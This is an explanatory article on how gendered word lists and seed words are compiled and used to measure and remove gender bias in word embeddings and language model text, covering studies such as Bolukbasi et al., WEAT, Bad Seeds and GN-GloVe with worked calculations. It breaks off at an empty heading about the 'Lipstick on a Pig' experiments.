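# Why gendered word lists miss gender bias in English text: two-gender labels, explicitly gendered words and gender that depends on context

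## What gendered word lists are for, and three objections to them

A gendered word list is a fixed list of words, each labeled male, female or, in some lists, neutral. Researchers and companies use these lists to measure and reduce gender bias in English text, mostly in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Programs that learn from text also learn the biases of the people who wrote it, and a gendered word list is about the simplest tool for detecting them.

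The rows below come from a list that You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) compiled in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* to check the wording of sentences written by language models (programs that predict and produce text). The full list has 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms.

| Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| he | she | they |
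| man | woman | person |
| father | mother | parent |
| husband | wife | spouse |
| waiter | waitress | server |
| policeman | policewoman | police officer |
| actor | actress | (none) |

The last row lists "actor" as masculine, but many people use it for a performer of any gender. You et al. knew this, so when they generated test sentences from a similar set of words, they required each sentence to include a pronoun that made the gender clear.

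Gendered word lists have five main uses. One is measurement, in which a researcher counts the listed words in a text or checks how closely other words are associated with them. Another is removing gender from word embeddings, the numerical representations of words described below, where a program uses the list to identify words that should keep their gender. An engineer can also delete the listed words from a document, so that a system reading it has less information for guessing someone's gender. Or the engineer can add a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" becomes "she" and "father" becomes "mother". This is called counterfactual data augmentation, and Dinan et al. (2020) tried it on chatbots in *Queens are Powerful too*. Finally, a program can label a whole text masculine or feminine, depending on whether it contains more words from the masculine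 or the feminine column.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from the words around it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word.

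Cosine similarity measures how alike two vectors are. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and −1 that they point in opposite ways.

A toy embedding might represent each word with two numbers: man = (0.6, 0.8), woman = (−0.6, 0.8) and nurse = (−0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator of the similarity formula is 1. The similarity of "nurse" and "woman" is 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936, and that of "nurse" and "man" is −0.168 + 0.768 = 0.600. The difference between the two similarities suggests bias. The closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is not evidence of bias by itself, as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to human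 beings.

One number is often more convenient than two. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives (1.2, 0), and scaling the result to length 1 gives (1, 0), the gender direction of the toy embedding. The cosine of "nurse" with this direction is −0.28, so the word leans female. "Brother" would lean male, which is unobjectionable because being male is part of the word's meaning. The program cannot distinguish these two cases from the numbers alone, so somebody has to supply a list of words that are gendered by definition.

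Real embeddings are messier, and researchers usually combine several pairs of words, called seed words. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) took five pairs (man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl), averaged their vector differences in each of 12 models, and scored 103,428 English words and phrases by their cosine with the result. They found that abstract terms tend to score as more masculine. On a 1-to-5 scale of concreteness, the most feminine tenth of the terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness is weak, −0.174 on average, but it was negative in all 12 models.

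### Two meanings of "bias"

Whether the lean of a word like "nurse" counts as bias depends on how bias is defined. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, define gender bias statistically, as any difference between texts that correlates with gender, beyond explicit markers such as pronouns and names. They imagine a future in which texts about men, women and people of other genders no longer differ in this way, so a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, would guess gender at close to chance level. Today's classifiers do much better than chance, so today's text is biased in this sense.

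According to a footnote in the same paper, other writers reserve the word "bias" for disparities that are "objectionable for societal reasons". Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) use it in this sense in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, where they introduce gender bias as systematic, unequal treatment of people because of their gender. They divide the resulting harms into representational ones, such as portraying a group through stereotypes, and allocational ones, such as shutting people out of jobs.

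The two senses of bias do not always coincide, because a statistical difference can be harmless and harm can occur without one. "Pregnant" is one of the adjectives that Dinan and colleagues found most over-represented in Wikipedia's biographies of women, which in itself harms nobody. A single insult can do harm without noticeably changing any average. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in data used to train OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In about 2.1 million example exchanges, the researchers counted 2,412,130 female words from their list and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. But when the same data mentioned one of the 15 occupations under study, the person was usually male, and the mostly female exceptions were caring and secretarial jobs. Someone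 worried about stereotypes would care more about this pattern, which the word count does not reveal and which the researchers found with a classifier. A word list can measure statistical differences, but deciding which of them matter takes a separate judgement.

### The case that Dinan and colleagues made against lists

Dinan and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research, object to word lists in one paragraph, as part of explaining why they trained classifiers. They grant that lists "provided a solid start" but argue that lists are insufficient. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

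The first objection is that the lists cover only two genders. English lists of the time had two columns, with words such as "sister" in one and "brother" in the other, and the paper calls this binary "wholly inadequate for the task". The paper does not explain why at that point, but one clear problem is that someone who goes by singular "they" has no entry in either column, so a biography of that person scores zero, just like an article that mentions no people. Stańczak and Augenstein reviewed 304 papers and found that most research treats gender as binary. They list misgendering and the erasure of non-binary people among the harms that can result.

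This objection applies more to the lists that existed in 2020 than to word lists in general, since anybody can add a neutral column. But that only partly solves the problem, because words like "person" and "spouse" leave gender unstated and don't indicate that someone is neither a man nor a woman. The 2020 alternative has the same weakness. Its labels are masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown, and "neutral" covers both characters with a non-binary identity and things like a magic tree. The researchers concede in a footnote that the subject needs more careful study than untrained online workers could give it.

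An explicitly gendered word, such as "sister" or "he", has a gender in its dictionary meaning, which linguists call lexical gender. A statistically gendered word has no gender in its definition but occurs much more often in text about, by or to people of one gender. To find such words, Dinan and colleagues took the verbs, adjectives and adverbs that appear more than 500 times in a large set of Wikipedia biographies, and compared how common each word is in biographies of one gender with how common it is overall. "Blonde", "kisses" and "romantically" were relatively common in women's biographies, and "presiding", "oversee" and "finance" in men's. A biography could be full of such words and still score zero on a list of explicitly gendered ones. A longer list would not help if its compilers still chose words by their definitions, which is why Dinan and colleagues describe existing lists as limited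 "by construction".

The claim about "all" English lists is too strong even by the paper's own account, which a few lines earlier describes the lists as only "sometimes also explicitly" gendered. It also doesn't fit every later list. The female list in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) includes "aunt" and "queen", but also "fragile", "hysterical", "sick" and "terrible". Such a list avoids the objection, but a plain count would then add a point for femininity to a story about a terrible winter.

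The second reply is that explicitly gendered words can help identify the others. In the 2016 study, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition and, separately, for words that match a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They then sorted each word by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". The result agreed with the crowd for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotypes. So with an embedding, a list of two words can help identify many others. The objection is strongest for programs that handle only the words on the list, as in counting, deleting and swapping.

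The third part concerns context-dependent gender, which readers infer from the surrounding words or the situation rather than from any single word. The paper's examples are "bag", which disparages an elderly woman when it follows "old", and "cup", which hints at a man when it follows "wear", because men wear protective cups for contact sports. Putting "bag" on a word list would make every shopping bag count as a reference to a woman, while leaving it off would miss the insult. Listing the whole phrase "old bag" works better, but it would still wrongly count "an old bag of flour".

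The same problem affects words that are already on the lists. People say "oh man" to nobody in particular, women can man a station, and a government can grandfather a regulation, all examples from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, compared science fiction with general fiction by hiding words such as "man" and "woman" and having a model guess the missing word. They first had to sort the uses of "man" by sense and discard those that meant humankind, a step that "woman" and "person" did not need. Of the three objections, this is the hardest to answer by improving a list, because a list gives each word a fixed label and a word's gender can change from one use to the next.

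### About, to and as

Before raising these three objections, the paper points out that gender can enter an utterance through the person it is *about*, the person it is addressed *to*, and the person someone speaks *as*. Word lists don't distinguish between these. In the paper's example, "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", a woman is speaking to a man. The counting rule that Dinan and colleagues used for comparison labels a text with whichever gender has more listed words in it, or as neutral if there is a tie or no listed words. This rule labels the greeting neutral whether or not the list includes first names. If it does, John and Jane tie, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to count.

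In practice, listed words mostly indicate the gender of the person being discussed. The "her" in "I went for a coffee with my friend and her dog" is good evidence of the friend's gender but no evidence of the speaker's. The authors saw this when they had a model write as a woman would speak, and 51% of the listed words in the output were masculine. Gadhia and colleagues had language models write stories about workers whose gender the prompt stated, and 15.9% of the stories were in the first person, with no gendered pronoun anywhere. They dropped the idea of counting pronouns and had a second language model judge the gender, which matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

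### Why people go on using lists

Researchers still use gendered word lists despite these objections. Three of the 2026 papers above depend on them. One uses five pairs of seed words for 12 models, one uses a list for a count over the training data of OLMo 3, and one scores rewritten sentences with a three-column lexicon. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, uses a list of 21 female and 21 male terms.

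A gendered word list takes little work to apply, because nobody has to label examples or train a model, and millions of words are no harder to count than a thousand. Anyone can also read the list and disagree with it, whereas a trained classifier has no such list to check. Gadhia and colleagues print theirs in full and point out that "miss" and "pop" have other senses, so their totals are an upper limit on gendered use. A list also gives the same answer every time, so it is easy to test how far a result depends on the choice of list. The study of vision-language models repeated its analysis with two other lists, one of family words, roles and pronouns and one of first names only. Guilbeault and Desikan could likewise cite their earlier work, in which scores of this kind had held up against human judgements and under a different choice of pairs.

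Lists are also usually right about the words they contain. "She", "mother" and "waitress" nearly always refer to someone female, and Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" for one of their measurements partly because the pronouns have fewer other senses. The 2020 objection is mostly that lists fail to register some gender, but a tool that misses many cases can still be reliable about the ones it finds. Dinan and colleagues say of their own comparison that a list works best when the aim is to control whether a model's output contains the words on that list.

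## Compiling a list, and how much the choice of words changes the result

Anyone who uses a gendered word list has to choose the words or trust someone else's choice. Many researchers have reused the words that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose in 2016. That team wanted to remove gender from most words in an embedding while keeping it in words such as "queen", so they needed a list of exceptions. An appendix to their paper explains how they compiled it.

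### From 14 search words to 6,449 entries

They began with 26,377 fairly common words and short phrases from the Google News embedding and looked them up in WordNet, a dictionary that programs can read. A word became a candidate if its definition contained any of 14 words, in the singular or plural: "female", "male", "woman", "man", "girl", "boy", "sister", "brother", "daughter", "son", "grandmother", "grandfather", "wife" or "husband". For words with several senses, they used the definition of the most frequent one. They then went through the hundreds of candidates by hand.

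They had to do this because a definition can mention gender even when the word itself has none. WordNet defines "mating" as the pairing of a male and a female, but the word applies to both animals. It defines a vest as a men's undergarment, but the researchers treated all clothing as neutral, since people of every gender wear every type. They had web search in mind and called a word neutral when in doubt.

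The rule did not settle every case. The appendix names three words that people mostly associate with one gender but that have exceptions: "beard" (some women have beards), "estrogen" (men's bodies contain small amounts of it) and "rabbi" (Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis). The final list of 218 words includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi", and "baritone" but not "soprano". It also includes "deer" and "viagra". After removing gender from the unlisted words, the team had a program look for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. The results included "deer" and "elk", and "viagra" and "cialis", probably because "deer" and "viagra" kept a slight gender association by being on the list, while "elk" and "cialis" lost theirs. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and recommend adapting it to the application.

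The complete embedding has 3 million entries, too many to check by hand, so the team trained a classifier on the 218 listed words and the 26,159 others. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups of vectors with a flat boundary. They ran it on the remaining entries and added everything it labelled as gendered. This brought the list to 6,449 entries, about 97% of which came from the classifier.

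They repeatedly trained the classifier on nine tenths of the words and tested it on the remaining tenth. Its accuracy was well over 99%, its balanced accuracy was 95.12% and its F-score was only 0.627. These numbers differ so much because gendered words are rare. A program that called every word neutral would be wrong about only 218 of the 26,377 words, an accuracy of 99.2%, so high accuracy is almost no evidence that a classifier works.

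Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, by averaging the share of gendered words and the share of neutral words that the classifier gets right. The F-score ignores the neutral words that the classifier correctly leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of the words labelled gendered that really are, with recall, the share of the gendered words that the classifier finds:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

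All three scores can be true at once. For example, suppose a classifier finds 200 of the 218 gendered words and wrongly labels 220 neutral words as gendered.

| Score | Calculation | Invented classifier | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26,139 / 26,377 | 99.1% | well over 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of 200/218 and 25,939/26,159 | 95.5% | 95.12% |
| F-score | precision 200/420, recall 200/218 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

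More than half of the words this classifier adds to the list may be mistakes. The share could be lower, because other combinations of precision and recall would give the same F-score, but the F-score is still the measure to use when a program will add thousands of words. It is calculated as if the 218 words were all correct, so a classifier that correctly labeled "deer" neutral would score lower for doing so.

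Embeddings can also lengthen other kinds of list. In *Gender Bias in Text*, Doughman and Khreich (2022) compiled a list of terms that exclude people, such as "chairman" and "manpower". They took 86 terms from a United Nations guide to gender-sensitive language and used an embedding to find more words with similar meanings.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Many studies need only a few seed words, because they use them to score other words. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. The association of a single word w with A rather than B is

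s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B)

and the score for the whole test is

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over the words x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over the words y in Y)

A positive score means that the words in X are more strongly associated with A, relative to B, than the words in Y are. In the toy embedding from the previous section, "nurse" had a similarity of 0.600 to "man" and 0.936 to "woman", so its association with "man" relative to "woman" is 0.600 − 0.936 = −0.336. If "engineer" had the vector (0.28, 0.96), its association would be +0.336. With "engineer" as X and "nurse" as Y, the score is 0.336 − (−0.336) = 0.672.

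To find out whether a score could be a coincidence, the researcher pools the target words, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and computes the score for each split. Several of the 2017 tests had eight words in each target set, and 16 words can be divided into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. If hardly any of these splits gives a score as high as the original one, the result is statistically significant. But this procedure only reshuffles words the researcher has already chosen, so it doesn't show how the result would change with different words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) investigates that question.

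### Where seed words come from

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Some sets concern gender, and others concern race, class, religion or pleasantness. The largest has 1,460 words. Antoniak and Mimno identified seven kinds of source for the words. Many papers used more than one, so the counts in the table add up to more than 18.

| Source of the words | Papers | Main weakness |
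|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | Unsuitable words get in unless somebody removes them |
| Earlier research on bias | 7 | The words may be rarer, or mean something else, in new texts |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | A good reputation can replace a fresh check |
| The authors' own selection | 5 | The authors have to notice their own biases |
| Dictionaries and published lexicons | 3 | Success in one field does not guarantee success in another |
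| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes can end up on the list |
| Government population data | 2 | The data are mostly American and use crude categories |

Some of the sets contain words that undermine their purpose. One set for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so using it to test whether a text associates women with domestic work would partly test whether the text associates women with mothers. A set for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The seed words were also sometimes hard to find. Some authors left them in program code, others gave contradictory versions in different places, and the complete list for one paper could not be found.

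### Six versions of "female"

To test how much the choice of words matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of some kinds of book portray women more negatively than reviews of other kinds. They trained embeddings on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and on 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies from the website Goodreads. They then measured how close each of six published sets of "female" words was to the average of the vectors for unpleasant words.

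In the romance reviews, all six sets gave similar results. In the history and biography reviews, the results varied widely, and the scholar could reach different conclusions about the two genres depending on which set she picked. Results from the Google News embedding also varied a lot, so the problem is not limited to small collections of text.

The words in each set make this less surprising. One set consists mostly of very common words such as "woman", "she" and "her". Another has "empress", "duchess", "goddess" and "witch", and a third has "coquette", "nun", "governess" and "widow". These words plausibly appear alongside different words in a biography than in a love story. The sixth set contains occupations that people stereotype as female, including "nanny", "hairdresser" and "librarians". Leaving it out of the comparison would be fair, since it was meant to capture a stereotype and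 not the meaning of "female". The other five can all reasonably be taken to mean "female".

The experiment measured only how close female words were to unpleasantness, with no male words for comparison. It therefore shows that one component of a bias score is unstable, but not how much a full WEAT score would change.

In another test, which did use both genders, rare words separated female from male less well than common ones did. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary of a collection of Wikipedia articles along the direction between a female seed set and a male one, and measured how far apart the two sets ended up on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets with words such as "sister", "mother" and "aunt" and their male counterparts scored 0.909. Sets with "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" and their counterparts "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" scored only 0.375.

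The pairing of the words also matters. Ten pairs such as "she" and "he" normally share one direction that accounts for much of the difference within each pair. When the two researchers kept the same 20 words but shuffled the partners, no direction stood out. The direction also depends on the text. In a collection of New York Times articles from April to June 2016, the words nearest the male end included "himself" and "his", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a pitcher for the New York Mets.

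Four researchers at the University of Amsterdam, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study. The original seed sets had been published but the code had not, so the team wrote its own from the paper's description and emails with Antoniak. Most of the results held, including the large differences between the six female sets. The original study had also found that two seed sets with similar meanings give a less distinct direction. Van der Togt and colleagues confirmed this for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but in the Goodreads reviews the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed. They also could not match the size of the original vocabularies, counting 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia collection where the original paper reports 546,828. The main finding held despite such differences in preparation, which counts in its favour.

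### How stable the scores are

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) of the University of Sheffield scored 320 occupations for gender bias in the Google News embedding. They used the ten pairs of seed words from the 2016 study one pair at a time, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "gal" and "guy".

They compared three ways of computing a score. The simplest subtracts a word's cosine similarity to the male seed word from its similarity to the female one, as in WEAT. Relational inner product association (RIPA) scales the difference between the two seed vectors to length 1 and measures how far the word's vector extends along it. The neighbourhood method counts how many of the 100 neutral words nearest to the occupation lean female and how many lean male.

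With each of these methods, changing the seed words often changed whether an occupation leaned male or female. Under RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Agreement between the ten pairs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.45 for the simple difference, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood method. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs under the first two methods, and fewer than 15% did under the neighbourhood method.

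Replacing one pair with another changed a score by at least one standard deviation (computed over 48,088 common words) in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the method. The instability therefore wasn't limited to tiny changes, which might flip many occupations from male to female without meaning much because their scores are near zero. The form of the word also mattered. With "she" and "he", the simple difference made "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female.

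A good part of this is because each pair of seed words defines its own gender direction. The average cosine between two of the ten directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. That is close for vectors with 300 numbers, since randomly chosen word pairs average 0, but a word can still have a positive cosine with one direction and a negative cosine with another. In the toy embedding, "nurse" has a cosine of −0.28 with the direction (1, 0) and +0.69 with (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees away.

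Zhang and colleagues also tested words whose gender is mostly clear. Their list had 26 names of animals, such as "hen" and "rooster", half of them female. With "she" and "he" as seed words, the simple difference classified 20 of the 26 correctly. With "female" and "male", it classified only 14 correctly, about as many as expected by chance. The test is a little harsh, since "lion" and "duck" can refer to animals of either sex, but one might expect seed words as literal as "female" and "male" to do better.

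Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the seed words. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia and on two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. They used two training algorithms and 32 random starting points for each source, which produced 192 embeddings. They then scored words with 23 gender pairs and the same three methods.

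Most words got similar scores whatever the random starting point, although rare words were less dependable. In one set of Wikipedia embeddings, 0.1% of the full vocabulary had poor reliability, compared with 0.01% of 10,000 frequent words. Scores were also generally consistent across the 23 pairs, and Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of such consistency, was mostly above the usual threshold of 0.7. But agreement between the three scoring methods was low. The choice of training algorithm accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the methods agreed about a word, far more than the choice of text.

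The two studies may seem to contradict each other about seed words, but Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of a whole set of pairs and not of each pair. If all n pairs give equally variable scores and the average correlation between two pairs is r, then

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.1 is enough for an alpha of 0.72. Individual pairs can therefore disagree about "surgeon" while their average is fairly stable, so a result averaged over many pairs is more reliable than one that depends on a single pair. Averaging does not guarantee that the score measures the right thing, however. Du and colleagues tested only reliability, and they point out that their pairs all assume two genders.

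### Looking up gender in dictionaries

Hand-picked lists can be subjective and go out of date, so a program could look up a word's gender in dictionaries instead. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) presents such a program. It works much like the first step of the 2016 method, but replaces the manual check with counting and voting.

For each noun, the program retrieves the first four definitions from Merriam-Webster, WordNet and Dictionary.com and keeps the first 20 words of each. It then counts how often five male words ("man", "male", "husband", "son" and "father") and their female counterparts appear. For each dictionary, it labels the noun masculine if there are more male words, feminine if there are more female words, and neutral if the counts are equal, including when both are zero. The noun's final label is the majority label across the three dictionaries. A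 separate rule handles words ending in "-man", "-woman", "-boy" or "-girl", because WordNet defines a businessman as a person in business.

The program labelled 87% of 134 test nouns correctly, but Bartl and Leavy had used the same nouns to choose settings such as the number of definitions. A fairer test used 515 nouns from 1,000 random Wikipedia articles, which the research team had labelled by majority vote. The program got 84% of these right. With Merriam-Webster alone it got 82%, with WordNet alone 63% and with Dictionary.com alone 61%. The team had labelled 310 of the 515 nouns neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 60%, and WordNet and Dictionary.com were therefore of little use on their own.

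The mistakes come from the way people write definitions. WordNet's entry for "widow" begins "a woman whose husband is dead", which contains one female word and one male word, so WordNet counts as a vote for neutral. The program labeled "crew" masculine because one definition mentions men and women and another, about rowing, mentions only men. It also labeled "nurse", "soprano" and "menopause" feminine. It can miss "pope" because dictionary writers may assume readers know that popes are men.

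The 84% also doesn't account for gendered words that all three dictionaries failed to mark. The Wikipedia articles contained 12,643 different nouns, and the researchers checked only those that at least one dictionary had marked as masculine or feminine. The program cannot tell which sense of a word a writer had in mind, so "colt" gets the same label whether it means a young horse or a pistol.

The program can cover far more words than a person could and keep up as dictionaries change. It still depends on human judgement, because people write the dictionaries and also wrote the answers for the first test. That list of answers gives "renter" as the neutral counterpart of "landlord" and "landlady", although "renter" usually means the tenant.

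### Trying a second list

Every method of compiling a list involves arbitrary choices, so Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers publish their seed words, explain why they chose them and run a sensitivity check by comparing the results with those from other words. The 2026 study *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, which repeated its analysis with two other lists, shows why such a check is demanding.

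The study measures the gender associations of image patches inside a model. For each patch, it finds the 20 nearest words on a list and counts the male and female ones. The first alternative list, which has no names, has 28 words per gender. It includes 17 of the 21 female words on the main list (all but "feminine", "pregnant", "actress" and "heroine"), so similar results from the two lists would be weak evidence that the choice of words doesn't matter.

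The other alternative, a much harder test, consists of 101 female and 102 male first names, such as "Patricia" and "Kevin", and shares no words with the main list. If names and role nouns produce the same result, it probably doesn't come from a quirk of either list. If the results differ, the cause might still be something other than gender, since first names also carry information about age and ethnicity.

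As a control, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "male" and "female" among the listed words, and 98% of the signal disappeared. This is good evidence that the measurement depends on the gender of the words and not on some accident of the embedding, but only a second list can test whether another set of correctly labelled words would give the same result.

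## Cleaning word embeddings with a list

Hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues' main procedure for cleaning an embedding, uses three lists. The first contains ten pairs of words that define the gender direction. The second contains 6,449 exceptions, which keep their gender while a program removes it from all other words. The third contains pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", that should differ only in gender.

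### The gender direction

The ten pairs are "she" and "he", "her" and "his", "woman" and "man", "Mary" and "John", "herself" and "himself", "daughter" and "son", "mother" and "father", "gal" and "guy", "girl" and "boy", and "female" and "male". Their difference vectors aren't parallel, because gender isn't the only difference within each pair. Words have several senses, a pair can carry stereotypes of its own, and counts from any finite text are noisy.

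The program therefore looks for the direction that the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀ have most in common. This is the vector g of length 1 for which

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²

is as large as possible. Statisticians call g the first principal component. In the Google News embedding it accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. When the researchers put ten random vectors through the same calculation, no component stood out in this way, so the gender direction is unlikely to be an accident of noise.

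### Neutralising and equalising

The next step, neutralising, applies to every word that is not on the list of exceptions. The program calculates how far the word's vector w extends along g, subtracts that part, and rescales the rest to length 1:

w_g = (w · g) g

new w = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

Afterwards the word has a cosine of exactly 0 with the gender direction.

Equalising applies to the pairs on the third list. "Grandmother" may be closer than "grandfather" to "babysit" for reasons that have nothing to do with g, and neutralising "babysit" does not change that. For a pair a and b, the program computes

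μ = (a + b) / 2

ν = μ − μ_g

new a = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (a_g − μ_g) / ‖a_g − μ_g‖

and does the same for b. The two words now share everything except their gender component (ν is the shared part), and they sit at equal distances on either side of neutral.

Suppose that each word's vector has three numbers and the first is its position along the gender direction, with male words on the positive side. Let grandmother = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), grandfather = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and babysit = (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" has a similarity of 0.80 to "grandmother" and 0.64 to "grandfather". The average of the two grandparent vectors is (0, 0.72, 0.24), so equalising changes them to (−0.651, 0.72, 0.24) and (0.651, 0.72, 0.24). "Babysit" then has a similarity of 0.72 to each.

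Both "female" and "male" lean female in the Google News embedding, so without subtracting μ_g, the two words would end up with identical vectors.

A program that predicts text should give "grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "grandmother a regulation", but equalising erases the difference. For such cases the researchers offered a softer version, which balances removing gender against keeping the original similarities between words, but it removed less of the bias.

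### Results from 2016

In the main test, a program generated analogies by searching for pairs of words x and y that are fairly close together and whose difference x − y points the same way as "she" minus "he". Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs from the original embedding and in 6% after hard debiasing. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician". The number of appropriate analogies, such as "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer", stayed about the same.

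The embedding also remained useful for other purposes. Its scores on two word-similarity benchmarks went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on an analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0.

These are good results, but the analogy test is closely related to what the method changes. Once the program has equalised "she" and "he", their difference lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralised words is at right angles to g, so such a pair scores exactly 0 and cannot appear among the top analogies. Any stereotyped pair that remains must include a word that the program did not neutralise, as "deer" and "elk" did. Part of the drop from 19% to 6% therefore follows from the arithmetic, and we can't tell from it whether the neutralised words still fall into male and female groups.

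### Why the groups survive

A second toy example shows how they can. The vectors are nurse = (−0.3, 0.9, 0.32), receptionist = (−0.3, 0.8, 0.52) and captain = (0.3, −0.2, 0.93), where the first number is again the gender direction. Neutralising sets the first number of each word to 0 and rescales the rest.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, receptionist | 0.975 | 0.973 |
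| nurse, captain | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| receptionist, captain | 0.234 | 0.357 |

"Nurse" no longer leans female, but it is still almost as similar to "receptionist" as before and still far from "captain". The gender component contributed only 0.09 to the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist", and rescaling restored nearly all of that. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female and "captain" male can infer that "nurse" leaned female too.

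Real embeddings have hundreds of other numbers in place of the second and third, so there is more room for such groups. In 2019, two researchers tested whether the groups survive in practice after hard debiasing and after a newer method.

### GN-GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced the newer method in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. They criticized hard debiasing because mistakes by the classifier that picks out gendered words carry over into the result, and because the method deletes gender information that medicine and social science may need.

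Their alternative keeps gender but confines it to one place. It modifies GloVe, an algorithm that learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. In the modified version, GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), the last number in each vector is reserved for gender. During training the program minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the usual GloVe objective. J_D falls as the last numbers in the vectors for the listed male and female words move apart. J_E is the sum, over the neutral words, of the squared dot product between the rest of the word's vector and a gender direction. The program recalculates this direction from listed pairs in each round of training. A user who wants vectors without gender can then drop the last number.

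GN-GloVe needs no classifier, but it still needs word lists. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words by their WordNet definitions. The lists' influence shows in a test where a program must choose, from four pairs of words, the pair that differs in the same way as "he" and "she". The right answer is a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress", and one of the wrong answers is a stereotype such as "doctor" and "nurse".

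| Embedding | Correct, all 440 questions | Correct, 40 questions on pairs absent from the seed words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GloVe | 80.2% | 57.5% |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 84.1% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 75% |

The 40 questions involve only two pairs of gendered words, so the results in the last column are rough. Still, hard debiasing did no better there than random guessing, probably because it removed gender from words that should have kept it.

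Zhao and colleagues also tried the embeddings in a system for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Some test sentences matched a stereotype, such as "he" referring to a chief executive, and others reversed it. With standard GloVe, the system scored 76.2 on the stereotyped sentences and 46.0 on the reversed ones, a gap of 30.2 points. The gap was 15.7 with hard debiasing, 20.5 with GN-GloVe, and 16.1 with GN-GloVe without its gender number. Scores on an ordinary coreference test barely changed.

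### The "Lipstick on a Pig" experiments

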